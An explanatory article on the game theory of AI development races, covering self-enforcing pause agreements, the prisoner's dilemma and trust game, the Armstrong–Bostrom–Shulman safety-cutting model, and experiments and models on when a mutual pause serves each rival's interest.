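# Stable agreements to stop or slow an AI race: equilibria and incentive design

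## What a stable agreement between rival AI developers means

Rival AI developers may race even when each would prefer that all of them slow down. Research on stable agreements examines when a deal to stop, slow down or share the results would hold because every party gains by keeping it. Economists call such a deal a self-enforcing agreement because it needs no higher authority to compel the parties. The research draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the history of arms control. In a race, each developer advances capability as fast as it can because its rivals do. A pause is a halt to work that raises capability, though safety research may continue. Pacing means developing more slowly than one could, so that safety work keeps up.

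The heads of two leading AI companies described the problem at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Asked in one panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so," according to the newsletter Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In a joint session with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good and would require coordination. Amodei, who thought that AI better than people at everything might be only a year or two away, replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. When the chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that he could just slow down, he disagreed, saying that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and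 that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and quotes Amodei as endorsing the pause with the words "I would prefer that". Transformer also attributes those words to Amodei. But two transcripts, one from the World Economic Forum and one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), attribute them to Hassabis, who was answering a closing remark about slower progress. So Hassabis endorsed a pause provided everyone joined. Amodei wished for more time, but nobody in that session asked Amodei about a pause.

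Even if both men meant what they said, their shared preference would not be enough to secure a pause, because each controls only his own company. Whether a pause lasts depends on what each company would do once the other had paused, and a person can sincerely want everyone to pause while also wanting to cheat once the others have.

### Four games with the same two choices

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The tables below list A's payoff first and B's second. In most of them, the numbers show only how each developer ranks the outcomes, not how much it prefers one to another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes the same caveat about its own tables.

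The first table uses the payoffs for one round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where the choices are "Safe" and "Unsafe" development.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A races | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium here, because A could raise its payoff from 1 to 2.4 by racing while B held back. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, because A would drop from 2 to 0.6 if it alone switched to restraint, and B would also lose by switching alone. It is the only equilibrium, and both sides prefer it to mutual restraint because each gets 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call this game Deadlock, and neither side in it has a reason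 to seek an agreement.

Risk can change that. In the same study a developer that keeps choosing Unsafe builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game two developers that always play Safe earn 59 each, and two that always play Unsafe earn 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss, so mutual restraint comes out ahead once the risk passes about 13 percent. The temptation to play Unsafe in any given round remains. What results is a social dilemma, and the best known of these is the prisoner's dilemma:

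| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 1), though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A promise of restraint doesn't change these payoffs, so it gives neither side a reason to stop racing. Transformer describes the executives at Davos as caught in this prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how language models choose in such games, also classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. That classification was made to build a test, so it is weak evidence about actual companies. *Against racing to AGI* treats the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing, and disputes it.

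In the trust game, also known as the stag hunt, the best outcome is for both to hold back:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both restrain themselves and one where both race. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. Neither side gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but either may race if it doubts that the other will hold back. If the payoff numbers measured amounts and not just order, A would restrain itself only if it thought B at least 50% likely to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh find the same structure in a model of two firms whose technology raises the risk of a disaster that ends profits for both. While the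 risk is low relative to the profit from scaling up, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops.

There is also a game in which restraint is best whatever the other does:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A races | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

This fits a situation where a second racer mostly adds to the danger both face. *Against racing to AGI* leans toward this view. It argues that racing is, on balance, not in a country's own interest, because racing raises several risks, its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise suggests that self-interest could lead to a moratorium on superintelligence.

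The Davos remarks narrow the choice a little. A chief executive who wants everyone to slow down is not in Deadlock, and one who refuses to slow down alone does not believe that restraint is best whatever others do. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game remain, and they differ in whether a company would keep to a pause that it could see its rivals keeping. Hassabis's "I think so" doesn't settle that, because he was saying what he would advocate, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma would advocate the same thing.

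Real races unfold over time, so the parties can make threats and promises. Subgame perfection is the stricter requirement that each party's plan be its best option at every point the game could reach, including the points its threats are meant to prevent. If a state threatens to retaliate against cheating but would back down when the time came, the threat won't deter rivals who can foresee that.

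### Three tests

Any proposed agreement has to pass the same three tests.

The participation condition requires that a party do at least as well by joining as by staying out. The compliance condition requires that a party do at least as well by keeping the agreement as by cheating on it. An agreement can meet one condition and fail the other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both developers would sign up to a mutual pause (3 is better than 2), but both would then break it (4 is better than 3). A treaty with heavy fines for cheating gives every signatory a reason to comply, but it also gives a leader that expects to win an unrestrained race a reason not to sign.

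What cheating pays depends on what happens next. Call a secret or open advance by one party, while the others keep to the pause, a breakout. Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as amounts, and let $q$ be the chance that the others notice a breakout and resume racing in time. The cheat then gets 2 with probability $q$ and 4 otherwise, and compliance pays if

$$3 \ge 2q + 4(1-q), \quad \text{that is, if } q \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

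The third test is whether both conditions stay true as the technology changes. If a breakout becomes more valuable, so that an undetected one has a payoff of 10 instead of 4, the same calculation requires $q$ to be at least 7/8. An inspection system that catches three in four cheats would have been enough to sustain the agreement at the old payoff but not at the new one, even though the system is no weaker. Chips and algorithms can keep improving during a pause that doesn't cover them, which raises the value of a breakout. A rising risk of disaster has the opposite effect, because it lowers the value of racing itself.

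An AI race can slow without any agreement. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports Hassabis's view that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory, together with a pullback in open research, had limited how fast AI could scale. A shortage can slow a race without requiring rivals to trust each other, but only until supply catches up.

### Changing the game

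If an agreement fails a test, one can try to change the payoffs. A mechanism is a set of rules, payments or checks intended to lead self-interested parties to choose a particular outcome. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose a developer that races while the other holds back faces a penalty of 2. Cheating on a restrained partner now yields 2, less than the 3 from restraint. Mutual racing still yields 2, against 1 for holding back alone, so the game becomes a trust game with a good equilibrium, in which both hold back, and a bad one, in which both race. If the same penalty applies to racing in every case, restraint is best whatever the other developer does.

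A government can enforce that penalty within its own country, but no authority can enforce it between states. The other parties therefore have to impose it themselves, even though doing so hurts them too. Their threat is credible only if they would still want to carry it out after a breakout.

Mechanisms for AI can aim to stop or slow a race, or to deploy general AI (systems able to do most kinds of mental work) to wide benefit. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other, since a pause can hold for years without distributing any benefits, and developers can share profits generously while going as fast as ever. But a promise to share the gains weakens the reason to race, because it reduces the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first developer to reach the goal is than the others.

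Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, suggests that such promises may be easiest to obtain early, because people discount the distant future, additional wealth matters less to those who have plenty, and nobody yet knows who will hold it. This is a good argument that developers would join an agreement, but it gives much less reason to expect them to comply, because a developer that has since pulled ahead knows who will hold the wealth and will judge its old promise differently.

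### Where the question comes from

The idea that enemies can cooperate for selfish reasons is older than the AI debate. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, who share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting its violence if it comes, and spending less on preparing for it. This cooperation doesn't require them to like each other or give up their rivalry.

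Allan Dafoe's research agenda, written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the question to AI. In the section on race dynamics, Dafoe identifies large gains from relative advantage as the defining feature of a technology race. These gains push the racers to trade away safety. In the next section, he asks how to avoid such a race or end one already under way, and offers six conjectures about when international cooperation is more likely. The table lists them alongside the three tests.

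| Condition | Test it bears on | How AI looked to Dafoe in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see great danger in having no deal, and little return on acting alone | Joining | Promising, if they come to see the danger |
| The parties otherwise trust each other | Joining, and choosing restraint in a trust game | Promising: China and the West got on fairly well by the standards of arms races |
| They agree on what counts as compliance | Complying | Worse than other fields |
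| Compliance is easy, public and quick to verify | Complying | Worse, though technical work might help |
| Being cheated does limited harm: breakout takes long, defence has the edge, nothing transformative is near | Complying, and lasting as technology changes | Worse, though technical work might help |
| Little else tempts a party to cheat | Complying | Worse than other fields |

Most of the difficulty is in compliance. One of the two promising entries also looks less promising now. At the same Davos meeting, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a "rupture" in the international order and of intensifying rivalry between great powers, and Transformer concluded that any agreement that depends on trusting the United States looked out of reach.

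Dafoe also sketches four kinds of outside body that could help. The weakest would set safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means. A stronger one, modelled on the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violations. A third could enforce the rules with its own power, and a fourth would itself control the dangerous technology, as a monopoly outside the great powers' reach. The last two would provide the higher authority that a self-enforcing agreement lacks. They would make compliance easier but joining much harder, because the strongest states would have to give up power to create them. Dafoe also hoped for a "self-enforcing" model of governance appealing enough to lead the parties out of their rivalry.

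### Companies and states

Companies and governments are making these choices at the same time, and each group limits the other. Amodei's remark about enforceable agreements concerned states. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, what remained would be a competition between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out." This is optimistic because it assumes that withholding chips would hold China back far enough to matter, and it leaves out the other American developers, who would gain if only Anthropic and Google DeepMind slowed down. Still, an agreement does seem easier to reach between companies in one country than between states, because a government can bind all the companies in its country, while no higher authority can bind two governments.

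A government that signs a pause is making a promise about how private companies will behave, and it can keep that promise only if it can see what they are doing and stop them. Dafoe lists the legal tools a state could use to take control of AI companies among the open questions. A government may also not want its companies to slow down if it regards them as national champions, so two firms that agreed on a slower pace could come under pressure from their own state to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model of two firms may also describe two states. The model does not include firms and states together, so it leaves out the case where a company is willing to slow down but can't because of its government.

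In July 2026, employees of several AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Their statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point, Fortune (2026) reported.

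## Why competitors cut safety when they race

The games in the previous section gave each developer two choices, to hold back or to race. Actual developers also choose how careful to be, and care takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models this trade-off in a form that can be solved by hand.

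### How much safety a lead buys

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability $c$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Only the winner's precautions matter, and a disaster is equally bad for every team.

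A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. In this model $e$ is therefore the winner's advantage. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call $e$ "enmity", but a team can have a high $e$ without hating its rivals, simply because it would be much worse off if it lost.

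Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below $s - D$. Overtaking is therefore worth at most $s - D$ to it, because that is the chance that its hastier project works. Holding back is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up holds back when

$$(1-e)s \ge s - D, \quad \text{that is, if } s \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

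The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it picks $D/e$, or 1 if $D/e$ is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula. For a lead of 0.2 it gives:

| Enmity $e$ | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

In the middle row, if the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake by dropping to just under 0.4. It would then expect a payoff of almost 0.4, against 0.3 for holding back. The leader can foresee this, so it lowers its own level to 0.4. The teams could also reach this point without working it out in advance, if each trimmed its precautions a little in response to the others until none gained by trimming further.

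If the two teams in that row agreed on full safety, the leader would expect 1 instead of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.5 instead of 0.2, so both would sign. But the runner-up could then cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would let it win and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. The agreement meets the participation condition but fails the compliance condition, as a mutual pause does in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, only the runner-up is tempted to cheat. The leader would win at full safety anyway, so its only reason to cut corners is fear that the runner-up will. Full safety needs no enforcement once the lead is at least $e$.

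### Rivalry, numbers and knowledge

In the formula, more enmity means less safety. To study the other influences, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability outweigh any gain from skimping on safety. When $\mu$ is close to zero, teams differ so little that the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. The technology largely determines $\mu$, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward approaches in which taking risks gains little.

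Extra teams usually make things worse. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses safety $\mu/(en)$, capped at 1, where $n$ is the number of teams. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose 0.4. If all capabilities are public, going from two teams to five with the same values raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. That is a poor reason to split up teams, and the paper's practical advice is to encourage mergers.

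What surprised Armstrong and colleagues was the effect of information. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 4$ | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. A dangerous outcome then requires a weak winner, which happens only if all the teams are weak. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to $1/\mu^n$ as $\mu$ grows. When all capabilities are public, the danger arises when the second team is close behind the leader, however strong both are, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to $1/\mu$. Two strong teams that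 would each have been careful therefore take risks when they learn that they are evenly matched.

The first row shows the opposite result because public information also lets a team that is far ahead know that it can be careful and still expect to win. When enmity is low and $\mu$ is small, this benefit can outweigh the harm from close races.

The paper argues that a team might not know its own capability because AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it. That argument is weaker for companies that already sell competing models and can compare them, so the two right-hand columns are more relevant to those companies.

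### When the better team can still lose

In Armstrong's model the slightest edge in score wins the race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, then

$$P(\text{state 1 wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)}.$$

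The number $m$ measures how strongly a lead in score affects who wins the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when $m = 1$, 65% when $m = 6$, and 88% when $m = 20$. In the limit of infinite $m$, the competitor with the higher score always wins, and the equilibrium is the one Armstrong and colleagues found.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how much luck matters. With enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when $m$ is above about 6, and safer below that. Two states that know they are neck and neck cut safety because a little extra speed greatly improves their chance of winning. When $m$ is lower, luck matters more and extra speed helps less, so both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less, because the risk there comes mostly from states that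 suspect they are behind. Public information can show such a state that it has no hope of catching up. Risk is still never higher when states don't know their own capability either.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing results on nuclear fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The pattern fits, but the spread of a world war during those years would alone explain much of the hurry.

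They also compare cases by what rivals knew about each other. In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles against four Soviet ones, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The United States had wrongly thought it was behind and raced against a rival that was building very few missiles. In the space race, accurate public information had the same effect. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close competitor, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had been content to let run slowly. They picked these cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it. The missile race was also partly about numbers of weapons, whereas the model concerns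 the risks of building a new one.

The same paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state controls only part of the total risk and has less reason to take precautions. When nobody knows any state's capability, enmity is 0.9, and the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, the safety level that states choose falls by up to 45%. This version is closer to AI development, because each developer trains and tests its own systems whether or not it finishes first.

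A big lead does not always reduce risk either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivalry is moderate, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a wider gap goes with more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. In Armstrong's formula, a wider gap goes with less risk at every level of enmity. Because the models disagree about high enmity, it is unwise to rely on a lead for safety if the follower can't accept losing.

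These models don't settle whether developers should be open about their progress, because teams in them use information only to decide how hard to race. Rivals who have an agreement would also use it to check whether the others were complying. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that use to later research, but it matters a great deal when secrecy is considered over time.

### Many rounds, and a rival who can respond

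Each team in Armstrong's model decides once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two developers choose between SAFE and UNSAFE work in each round. A developer that always plays SAFE needs $W$ rounds to reach the goal, while one that always plays UNSAFE works $v$ times as fast and needs $W/v$. Each round, the two share the revenue from their current products in proportion to speed, and SAFE developers pay a cost for their precautions. The first to reach the goal wins a large prize $B$, and the two developers split it if they tie.

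The developer that cuts safety bears the risk. If it plays UNSAFE throughout, it loses everything with probability $p$. If it plays UNSAFE half the time, that probability is $p/2$. The model also includes a chance that others detect unsafe work and refuse the product. Han's later work develops this idea into sanctions.

Developers in this model tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more in their population, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The model is used to find which of three strategies spreads. One always plays SAFE, another always plays UNSAFE, and the third starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's last move.

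Consider a short race, in which the prize dwarfs the revenue along the way. Two safe developers share $B$ over $W$ rounds, so each earns $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe developers get there sooner and earn $v$ times as much per round, but each keeps it only with probability $1 - p$. Safe play is better for both when

$$1 > v(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}.$$

Which strategy spreads depends on how each does against a half-and-half mix of rivals. Count in units of $B/2W$. A safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and practically nothing against an unsafe one, to whom it loses the prize. An unsafe developer gets $2v$ against a safe rival and $v$ against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by $1 - p$. Safe play therefore spreads only when

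$$1 > 3v(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

If cutting safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Unsafe play takes over between these thresholds, although every developer would earn more if all played safe. Adding developers widens this range because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. With five developers, the range runs from 0.33 to 0.94.

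Tit-for-tat, or copying the rival's last move, doesn't help in a short race. By the time the careful developer retaliates, its rival is already ahead and will reach the prize first. In an agreement that relies on tit-for-tat, the threat to resume racing therefore deters nobody if a single round's head start decides the outcome.

In a long race, the revenue from each round matters more than the distant prize, and copying works much better. With the paper's standard values and no detection, copying holds off unsafe play once $p$ is above 0.25. Two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones until $p$ reaches 0.5, so the paper concludes that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. That conclusion depends on counting only the developers' earnings. The paper also examines risks that spread to the other racers, and the thresholds for the short race stay the same, but it doesn't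 count harm to the public. Including that harm would shrink the range of risk in which unsafe play looks desirable.

### Paying people to race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Han co-wrote, tested a version of this game with people. The researchers recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a technology company racing against one other participant. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner got 100 units, worth £2, on top of the small payments from each round, and players who tied split the prize.

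The participants could see each other's progress, earnings, last choice and accumulated risk, so this was a race with public information. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

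Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and the standardised difference between the groups was only –0.03. Appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict participants' choices.

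The researchers added the 10% group later. Its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference (0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations) that is barely statistically significant. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. When the analysis controls for nationality and other traits, the effect of maximum risk is no longer significant.

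The finding in the title came from unplanned analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 people. In the fullest analysis, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. If the chance of switching were otherwise 50%, that would raise it to 65%. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

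The second of these results is fragile. It is barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. It also changes direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Part of the difficulty is that players can get a step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than their rival, so a player's position partly reflects the player's own habits. The response to rivals looks more robust, but it also shrinks, to odds of about 1.3 ($p = 0.057$), in a separate analysis that gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. The researchers warn against reading any of these figures as cause and effect.

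### Thresholds in theory and choices in practice

The experiment's payoffs also allow a calculation of when each kind of play is stable. Let $p$ now stand for the maximum risk, and suppose for the moment that players commit to Safe or Unsafe for the whole game. Against a Safe rival, Safe earns 59 on average and Unsafe earns $121.6(1-p)$. Mutual Safe play is therefore stable once $p$ reaches about 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, Safe earns 5.4 and Unsafe earns $68(1-p)$, so mutual Unsafe play remains stable until $p$ reaches about 0.921. As the risk rises, the players pass through all four of the games described earlier:

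| Maximum risk | Which game it is | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Deadlock | Only Unsafe |
| 0.13 to 0.515 | Prisoner's dilemma | Only Unsafe |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Trust game | Both Safe, or both Unsafe |
| Above 0.921 | Restraint is best whatever the other does | Only Safe |

The 10% group was in the first row and the other two groups were in the third, which would fit the lack of any difference between those two. But this fit deserves little weight, because participants in the 10% group picked Safe more than a third of the time even though they were in Deadlock.

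The thresholds also stop holding when players can vary their choices. If one player always chooses Safe, the other can win by half a step by playing Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, this carries a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 units on average, against 59 for playing Safe throughout. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. When players can also use strategies that copy the rival's last move, Unsafe play is stable at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, while at 90% the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy. A player who promises unconditional restraint therefore gives a rival reason to cheat by just enough to win, even when the risk is high.

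### From participants to firms

An experiment like this can show whether people who face a given set of payoffs act as a theory predicts. This one gives some support to the idea that unsafe play provokes more unsafe play, and it counts against the hope that a higher personal risk is enough to make competitors careful. It doesn't measure how strongly an AI company would react to a rival's release, because the participants were strangers playing for a bonus of at most £5 over about nine rounds. A company has employees who may object, investors who may want more speed, and a reputation that it carries into the next race. The paper also lists as limitations that real races involve many competitors and regulators, and that competitors are unsure of each other's abilities.

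The experiment also differs from Armstrong's model in who bears the risk. A participant who fell behind was safe from any setback, which is why staying half a step back is a sensible strategy at 90%. In Armstrong's model, a disaster hurts the losers as much as the winner. If AI carries that kind of risk, a trailing developer has more reason to fear the leader's haste than any participant did, and the experiment doesn't measure how a developer would respond to that risk.

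The players also had no way to make a deal and could only react to what they saw each other do. The researchers suggest that future experiments test monitoring, commitments and a coordinated slowdown.

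## When a mutual pause is in each side's own interest

If an AI disaster would harm everyone, whether a state gains by pausing depends on how much its own pause lowers the risk and how much worse a disaster would be than losing the race.

### A worked example

Two states, A and B, each choose to pause or to race toward an AI system that brings a prize worth 1. If both pause, or if both race and avoid a catastrophe, they share the prize equally. A state that races alone and avoids a catastrophe keeps the whole prize. A lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15. Two racers cause one with probability 0.25, because either project can go wrong. A catastrophe destroys the prize and inflicts on each state a loss of $C$ times the prize's value. A's expected payoffs are as follows, and B's mirror them.

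| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | $0.5$ | $-0.15C$ |
| A races | $0.85 - 0.15C$ | $0.375 - 0.25C$ |

If A expects B to pause, A does best to pause too when

$$0.5 \ge 0.85 - 0.15C, \quad \text{that is, if } C \ge 2.33.$$

If A expects B to race, it does best to pause alone when

$$-0.15C \ge 0.375 - 0.25C, \quad \text{that is, if } C \ge 3.75.$$

| Cost of a catastrophe | Which game it is | What is stable |
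|---|---|---|
| Below 2.33 | Prisoner's dilemma | Only a race |
| 2.33 to 3.75 | Trust game | A mutual pause, or a race |
| Above 3.75 | Restraint is best whatever the other does | Only a mutual pause |

Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race at every value of $C$, even zero, since 0.5 is more than 0.375. But whether the pause meets the compliance condition depends on $C$.

In the middle range, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. At $C = 2.5$, pausing is in A's interest only if A is at least 83% sure that B will pause too. This threshold falls to 43% at $C = 3$ and 12.5% at $C = 3.5$.

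The upper threshold depends on how much risk a second racer adds. If two racers were no more dangerous than one, A would get $0.425 - 0.15C$ by joining B's race and $-0.15C$ by pausing alone. Racing would then be better by 0.425 whatever the value of $C$, because A would face the same risk either way and only racing would give it a chance at the prize. A mutual pause would still be stable for $C$ above 2.33. If instead each project had its own independent 15% risk, two racers would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.2775, and A would do better by pausing alone for $C$ above 2.83.

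### When one side is ahead

The two states in the example are equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six co-authors, lets one of them lead. Its subject is a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and its model has four variables:

- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
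- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and $1 - W$ if its rival does.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, falls on both states and can exceed the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, blurs the link between being ahead and winning.

A state that pauses takes complete precautions. A state that races causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15 if it wins, and gains 0.15 in capability over a rival that has paused. The chance of winning follows the formula from the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with $1/\sigma$ in place of $m$.

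Four situations can arise. In "Preemption" both states race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. "Trust" is the trust game. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races. With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the paper's formulas place these situations at the following values of $C$:

| Lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
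| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the follower races, appears once the lead exceeds about 0.13. At a lead of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. Pausing while the follower races lowers that to 62% but cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. The leader accepts this trade because it has so much to lose in a catastrophe. The follower has little to lose, and racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A large lead can therefore make the leader careful without producing a mutual pause.

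Reducing the winner's advantage, $W$, helps. At equal capability, lowering $W$ from 1 to 0.7 moves the range of $C$ for Trust from 1.6–8.9 down to 0.8–5.9. The choices depend on $W$ and $C$ only through the ratio $W/(1+C)$, which is the enmity of Armstrong's model in other units. Halving $W$ therefore has the same effect as doubling $1+C$.

More uncertainty also favors a pause: raising $\sigma$ to 0.2 lowers the two limits to 0.8 and 2.2. The paper interprets $\sigma$ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in its formulas, so $\sigma$ measures only the role of luck in the race.

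A "pause" in this model is also closer to pacing than to a halt, since a state that pauses alone at equal capability still wins 18% of the time and so must be developing something. The upper threshold depends on this chance of winning. Only the winner's precautions count, so if a pausing state could never win, a second racer would add no danger. As in the worked example, a state would then never gain by pausing alone.

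### How high is the perceived cost?

The paper bases its 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale, and respondents to an older survey put the total chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. This spread includes 15%, but none of these surveys measured how much racing adds to the risk compared with pausing. If racing carried a 5% risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the range for Trust at equal capability would be 2.9 to 5.2.

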